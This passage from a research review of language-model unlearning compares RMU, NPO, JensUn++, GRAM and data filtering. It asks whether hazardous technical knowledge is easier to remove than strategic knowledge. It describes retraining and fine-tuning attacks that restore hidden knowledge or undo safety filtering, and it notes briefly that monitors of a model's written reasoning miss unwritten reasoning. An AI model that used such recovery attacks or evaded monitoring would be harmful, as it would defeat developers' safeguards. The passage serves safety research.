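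Peleg and colleagues used several methods to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the disaster, training only on direct questions about it. After RMU, the model revealed 4 percent of the facts when they asked directly, but 100 percent when they used all the question types. After NPO, it revealed 16 percent when they asked directly and 96 percent with all the question types. Training on SUITE's more varied questions lowered the share revealed across all question types to 12 percent for NPO, but it stayed at 100 percent for RMU.

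Broader training examples also help a model keep harmless knowledge. After training on direct questions alone, the RMU model answered "Answer Answer Answer" when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". SUITE's training data therefore includes harmless questions containing words from the forbidden topic. A model trained on this data with JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' method, revealed none of the forbidden facts, and its accuracy on knowledge it should keep fell only slightly, from 51.1 to 50.5 percent.

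JensUn++ achieves this by training the model to refuse, for example by replying that it cannot verify the information. That is a better answer than gibberish, but it isn't how a model with no knowledge of the Challenger would reply. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, brief retraining undid refusal training, so covering many question wordings is not evidence of erasure. JensUn++ solves the separate problem of people getting around the unlearning by rephrasing a question.

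### Knowledge in removable modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) prepares for removal during pretraining. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add a small module to every layer for each subject that the developer may later want to remove, such as virology. The output of the expanded part of a layer is

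*h*_out = *E*_1(*h*_in) + *m*_2*E*_2(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*_in).

*E*_1 is the general part, which is always on. Each of the others is a module for one subject, with a switch *m* that is 1 (on) or 0 (off). When the model trains on virology papers, it uses both the general part and the virology module, but the module does more of the learning. When it trains on general text, it sometimes also uses a randomly chosen module, so that it works with or without that module. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and with it most of what the model learned from the virology papers.

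Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the general weights stay frozen while the model learns from text on dual-use topics. In the main experiments, however, the general weights also learned from some of this text, half of the time in the virology test. In a test with children's stories, always letting the general weights learn from the topics to be removed made the model better at everything, but retraining then brought back nearly all of the removed knowledge. Never letting them learn from those topics gave the best removal but the weakest general performance.

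Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtered models using the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict a text as well as the tested model. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. The table gives the results for children's stories on 48 topics, four of which the researchers made removable. The last column shows the ratio after 75 steps of retraining on 128 text samples from each removed topic.

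| Method | Other topics | Removable topics, kept | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio for removed topics is high even after filtering because predicting a story depends mostly on ordinary language. The important comparison is with the filtered models. GRAM matched them both before and after retraining, whereas retraining reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. A more realistic test used models of 800 million weights, with virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the removable subjects. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

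This is strong evidence when judged against a model that never saw the data, but only for a weak attacker. Retraining in the realistic test used about 0.5 million tokens per subject and one fixed learning rate. Roland and colleagues expect that more data or computation would partly restore the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model. They measured how well the models predict text but didn't test whether the models could answer questions or carry out tasks.

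Removal seemed to become more robust as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but the attack also became smaller relative to the training data. Its 0.5 million tokens equaled about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on a subject, but only about 0.2 percent of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

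GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it needs fewer training runs. With four modules, a single run yields 16 combinations of subjects, and a developer could delete some modules before releasing a model's weights while keeping them for approved users. GRAM also works better when labels are missing. When half of the training data had no labels, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because filtering had let the unlabelled hazardous texts through. Roland and colleagues suspect that a module that has specialised in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled texts on that subject.

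A simpler design did about as well in the realistic test. It trains a general model on filtered data and then adds a separate adapter for each subject. Deleting the adapters restores the filtered model exactly, so the only hidden knowledge that can remain is what the filter missed. But the adapters worked less well when combined, and the design had no comparable protection against missing labels.

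Neither design can remove knowledge from a model already trained in the usual way, because the developer has to choose the subjects and label at least some of the texts before the model learns from them. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible with any method where dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily.

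## Whether the contrast with strategic knowledge survives

Nearly all the experiments so far concern biology, cyber security or harmless stand-ins such as dates. But the claim that technical knowledge is easier to remove than strategic knowledge also needs evidence about knowledge of people, institutions and the model's own situation. Deeb and Roger's paper opens by naming cyber attacks, biological weapons and the manipulation of people as dangers, though its hazard questions cover only the first two. This gap matters most for the claim that technical knowledge is easier to remove after training, and least for the claim that it is easier to measure.

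### Measuring strategic knowledge

Researchers who study technical hazards have a shared test, filtered models to compare against, and a retraining method that can expose hidden facts. Unlearning research has paid much less attention to strategic knowledge. Shankar and colleagues name the four benchmarks that current evaluations rely on most: TOFU, which covers invented authors; RWKU, which covers famous people; WMDP, which covers hazardous technical knowledge; and MUSE, which covers text from books and news. None of them tests whether a model knows how to win someone's trust or what it knows about its own training.

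Tests of strategic knowledge exist outside unlearning research. Barez and colleagues cite work by Laine and colleagues (2024) and Perez and colleagues (2023) in which language models showed some knowledge of their creators, their own abilities and how developers train and release them. A researcher could run such a test before and after unlearning, but a lower score would leave open whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, as a lower WMDP score does. To answer that question, the researcher would need facts that don't help a model infer one another.

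Some strategic facts meet this condition, since knowing who chairs one company's board doesn't help a model work out who chairs another's. Deeb and Roger's exam questions already include one about which political leaders count as "transformational". Someone could collect several hundred facts about companies, laws and AI laboratories, make a model unlearn them all, retrain it on most of them and test it on the rest.

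Knowledge of how people behave is harder to split into independent facts than technical knowledge is. Suppose the retraining text states that people feel obliged to return a favour, and a held-out question asks why shops give away free samples. A model could work out the answer from the retraining text, or from general knowledge of people that no developer would want to remove. A correct answer after retraining would therefore not show that unlearning had left the fact about free samples in the weights.

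Such questions also make remaining knowledge harder to detect, because only the range between a model's score without the knowledge and its score with it is informative. With dates, those scores might be 31 and 65 percent, a range of 34 points. With questions about persuasion, common sense alone might give 70 percent and full knowledge 80 percent, a range of 10 points. Deeb and Roger's accuracies can be off by about 5.5 points, which is 16 percent of the first range but 55 percent of the second. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, it would take about 12 times as many questions about persuasion to get the same precision relative to the range.

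The failures of technical unlearning can support the claim that technical knowledge is easier to measure than strategic knowledge. WMDP and RMU appeared in March 2024, and by that October both Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger had shown that most of the knowledge remained. They could show this because the questions had agreed answers. If a company announced that it had removed a model's understanding of manipulation, critics would find it much harder to prove the company wrong.

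This argument is sound, and the measurement claim holds. But the advantage applies to independent facts on any subject, and the tests can show that a removal failed but not that it succeeded.

### Removal after training

In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy on hazard questions, historical dates and ordinary exam questions alike. The methods seem to hide whatever facts a model learned in pretraining, hazardous or not, since the dates include harmless ones such as the release of the arcade game Pac-Man. The exam questions come from MMLU, whose subjects include psychology, sociology and public relations, so the model may also have regained some facts about people and institutions. But Deeb and Roger sorted the MMLU subjects into ten groups and held out only two of them in turn, so those three subjects may have contributed little to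 the result.

The early methods removed at most slightly more technical knowledge than strategic knowledge. Retraining brought back about four fifths of the technical knowledge above chance, so even if these methods removed no strategic facts at all, the difference would be at most about a fifth. The difference could be larger with newer methods. When Xiao and colleagues tested CIR combined with MCU, a retrained model had only about 4 percent of its biology knowledge and 20 percent of its cyber security knowledge. The same combination might work equally well on facts about AI laboratories, or it might fail.

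Technical and strategic knowledge could also differ in how much removing them damages other abilities. A model that unlearns facts about viruses also loses some ordinary biology, and one that unlearns how people respond to flattery might lose the ability to write a tactful letter. A fair comparison would use technical and strategic facts that appear about equally often in the pretraining text and that the model knows equally well. It would allow the same loss of general ability for both, then measure how much of the removed knowledge returns after the same retraining. None of the experiments discussed here did this, so the claim that technical knowledge is easier to remove after training has been neither proven nor refuted.

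The closest comparison sets dangerous knowledge against toxic language. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to unlearn both in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For dangerous knowledge, they used a variant of RMU that controls the direction of the activations but not their size. The same loss lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent, whereas a loss designed for toxicity lowered it by 6 to 24 percent. The forget part of that loss is

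*L* = mean over toxic texts of Σ (*h*_i · *w*_i)², summed over the chosen layers *i*.

Here *h*_i is the list of activations at the last token in layer *i*, and *w*_i is the direction that a linear probe associates with toxicity in that layer. The loss is zero when the activations are at right angles to this direction in every chosen layer. Atil and colleagues use several layers because the direction changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

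The table shows their combined score, which multiplies success at unlearning by remaining general ability, after correcting the multiple-choice results for guessing. A model that lost all its dangerous knowledge and kept an MMLU score of 65 percent would get about 0.53.

| Model | Knowledge, original | Knowledge, RMU | Knowledge, new method | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, RMU | Toxicity, new method |
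|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The table gives little support for the idea that knowledge is easier to unlearn than behaviour. On three of the four models, RMU hardly changed the score for dangerous knowledge either. The new method's score of zero on Llama means that it reduced the model's general ability to about the level of guessing. The experiment shows that a loss designed for facts may not work on a habit of style, but it doesn't show whether the same loss would work on knowledge of people.

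Toxicity can also remain in a model's weights after it disappears from the output. Atil and colleagues cite Lee and other researchers (2024), a different team from the one that studied distillation, who examined a model that preference training (DPO) had made less toxic. The components that promote toxic text were still largely there, but small changes elsewhere made the activations bypass them. So training can hide a behaviour in much the same way as it can hide a fact.

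### Why filtering seems to work for facts but not for toxicity

The evidence for an advantage is strongest where developers keep knowledge out of training, because models trained without certain biology papers still lacked that knowledge after long retraining. O'Brien and colleagues expect this protection only for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. They do not expect it for propensities, such as tendencies to respond abusively or go along with harmful requests.

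They arrived at this hypothesis because two studies of harmful and toxic text seemed to contradict their own results. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1.7 billion weights that was meant to be safe from the start. Two classifiers scored web documents for harm, and each document received the higher score. The team also rewrote harmful texts to explain their context, added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and tagged unsafe passages. Together, these measures lowered the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. But filtering was only one of the measures, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, it sometimes made the safety-trained models easier to attack with prompts.

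Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models of about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, varying the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent. Before any steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their activations away from toxicity during text generation. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on none, but the benefit reversed when the share became too large.

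They explain this by how cleanly a model separates one concept from others. For a concept with direction *v*_i, they define

entanglement = the largest value of |*v*_i · *v*_j| over all other concepts *j*,

where each direction has length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny network that had to represent 12 features with only four activations, a feature with little training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding data brought it down towards their average of about 0.8. A developer who steers away from an entangled concept also disturbs its neighbours.

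If this applied to knowledge in general, it would count against the usual view of the asymmetry. Specialist virology is rare in the training text, so a model might entangle it with ordinary biology but represent something as common as flattery more cleanly. But the evidence is thin. In the billion-weight models, training on 25 percent 4chan text improved the average accuracy of toxicity probes by only about one point. Hu and colleagues' name lists also suggest that rarity can help unlearning, since the rarest pair of names never came back, so a rare fact may be easy to erase permanently even if it is hard to single out.

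O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two chatbots that Maini and colleagues had trained, one with filtering and one without. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tried 250 other requests. The filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one. When the attack used examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable.

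This supports the hypothesis, but the comparison with biology is loose. The chatbots had about a quarter as many weights as the biology models. Another language model graded the chatbots on whether they tried to comply and whether they succeeded, while the biology models answered factual questions. The filters also differed, since Maini and colleagues scored documents for harm and O'Brien and colleagues selected them by specialist vocabulary.

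A simpler explanation for both results is that examples of compliance teach a model a way of answering that also works for requests the examples never mention, while facts about one virus mostly don't supply the facts about another. Retraining can therefore give a model a propensity it never had, but it can give it facts only if the text contains them. The difference depends on whether learning one part of something gives a model the rest, which also determines whether Deeb and Roger's retraining test works.

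On this explanation, the toxicity results are relevant to a model's willingness to deceive, because that willingness is a propensity. But willingness is different from knowledge, and an honest assistant needs to know how fraudsters work to warn people about them. Facts about a laboratory's auditors or political situation resemble the biology facts, so filtering might keep them out about as well.

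The toxicity results are least informative about a general understanding of people. A harm classifier would probably pass a textbook on negotiation or a novel about a swindler, although both teach a reader how people come to trust one another. A developer would have to discard much of what people write to keep this knowledge out. Technical knowledge is therefore plausibly easier to keep out than a general understanding of people, though no experiment described here tested this. There is a much weaker case that it is easier to keep out than a set of strategic facts from a few sources.

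### Rare facts and general skills

The division between technical and strategic knowledge may be less useful than one between rare facts and general skills. Each subject contains both.

| | Rare facts | General skills |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The year in which a team first sequenced a certain plant | Reading program code |
| Strategic | The members of a laboratory's safety board | Predicting how a reader will react to a letter |

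Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because a person's data are specific items that a developer can identify. These data are relatively easy to remove, even though they are knowledge about people. The researchers expect more difficulty when knowledge appears in many documents, and the most when an ability emerges from basic competencies, such as language and reasoning, that no single document teaches.

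Some cyber security questions have the same measurement problem as persuasion, even though the field is technical. Finding a flaw in a program takes much of the skill that an honest programmer uses to repair one. Nearly half of WMDP's cyber questions ask the model to read code or similar material, and Deeb and Roger had to leave such questions out of their retraining test.

The unlearning scores don't clearly show that cyber knowledge is harder to suppress than biology knowledge. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 29 points in cyber security and 37 points in biology, but the smaller drop mainly reflects a lower starting score. After correction for guessing, the model still showed about 11 percent of its cyber knowledge and 4 percent of its biology knowledge. With MLP Breaking, the order reversed, and it showed about 7 percent of its cyber knowledge and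 13 percent of its biology knowledge. The questions also included no code-reading tasks, so the results can't show whether code-reading skill would have been harder to suppress than factual knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein model provides better evidence that skills behave differently. It improved at judging mutations in viral proteins after training only on non-viral ones. The subject was highly technical, but the model partly gained the missing ability by learning a permitted one.

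Still, skills can sometimes be removed. Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments removed multiplication and division from small models that kept most of their addition and subtraction. On cyber security text, GRAM, which stores subjects in separate modules, did about as well as filtering. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that skills rest on facts a developer could remove, such as the syntax a model must know to write Python. A commenter on the post suggests that skills might even be easier to edit than facts, because researchers have sometimes found and altered the part of a network that carries out a skill but have struggled to analyse large collections of unrelated facts in this way.

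These examples suggest that overlap with useful abilities matters more than whether something is a skill. Removing a model's knowledge of Python syntax would stop it from writing any Python code, malicious or not. Roger accepts this limit. He doesn't think removing information can stop a model from helping criminals if the developer wants it to help students use the same techniques in security competitions. Persuasion has a similar overlap, since writing a convincing charity appeal takes a good deal of knowledge about influencing readers.

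Roger nevertheless sees some value in removing known persuasion strategies. A model might work them out again, but current models would probably have to do so in their written reasoning, where a monitor could notice. Removal would help less with models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### The case for and against an artifact

The best reason to call the asymmetry an artifact is that technical knowledge seemed easy to remove largely because models scored low on tests, and a method that removes nothing can produce low scores. For example, refusal training gave Zephyr-7B a lower biology score than RMU did. Under a stricter test, hazardous facts came back much as historical dates did. Strategic knowledge had no comparable set of scores, so anyone who concluded from the early results that technical knowledge was easier to remove was comparing a measured drop in scores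 with an intuition about strategic knowledge.

However, the filtering results don't depend on the flawed tests. Filtered language models scored near chance on questions without answer options, and retraining them on unrelated text restored nothing. The protein experiments used no multiple-choice questions, and filtering still caused losses mostly confined to the excluded families. A filter can select dangerous technical material because it comes in recognisable documents, whether or not hazard tests exist.

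Strategic knowledge may lack good tests partly because it is hard to measure, as well as neglected. Independent facts about persuasion are hard to find because a model can infer much of the subject from ordinary knowledge of people. For the same reason, a model that had lost part of the subject could probably rebuild it. If so, the difficulty of measuring this knowledge is partly a sign that it is hard to remove.

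This argument is strong for general understanding, but it doesn't apply to facts such as the names on a safety board, and it applies equally to technical skills such as reading code. For facts learned in pretraining, the artifact explanation fits the evidence well, because the early methods hid hazardous and harmless facts alike. The remaining difference is probably that hazardous technical knowledge includes a larger share of rare facts from identifiable documents, while a model can infer more of strategic knowledge from everything else it learns. That difference may be large for biology but small for cybersecurity, because much of the field is ordinary programming.
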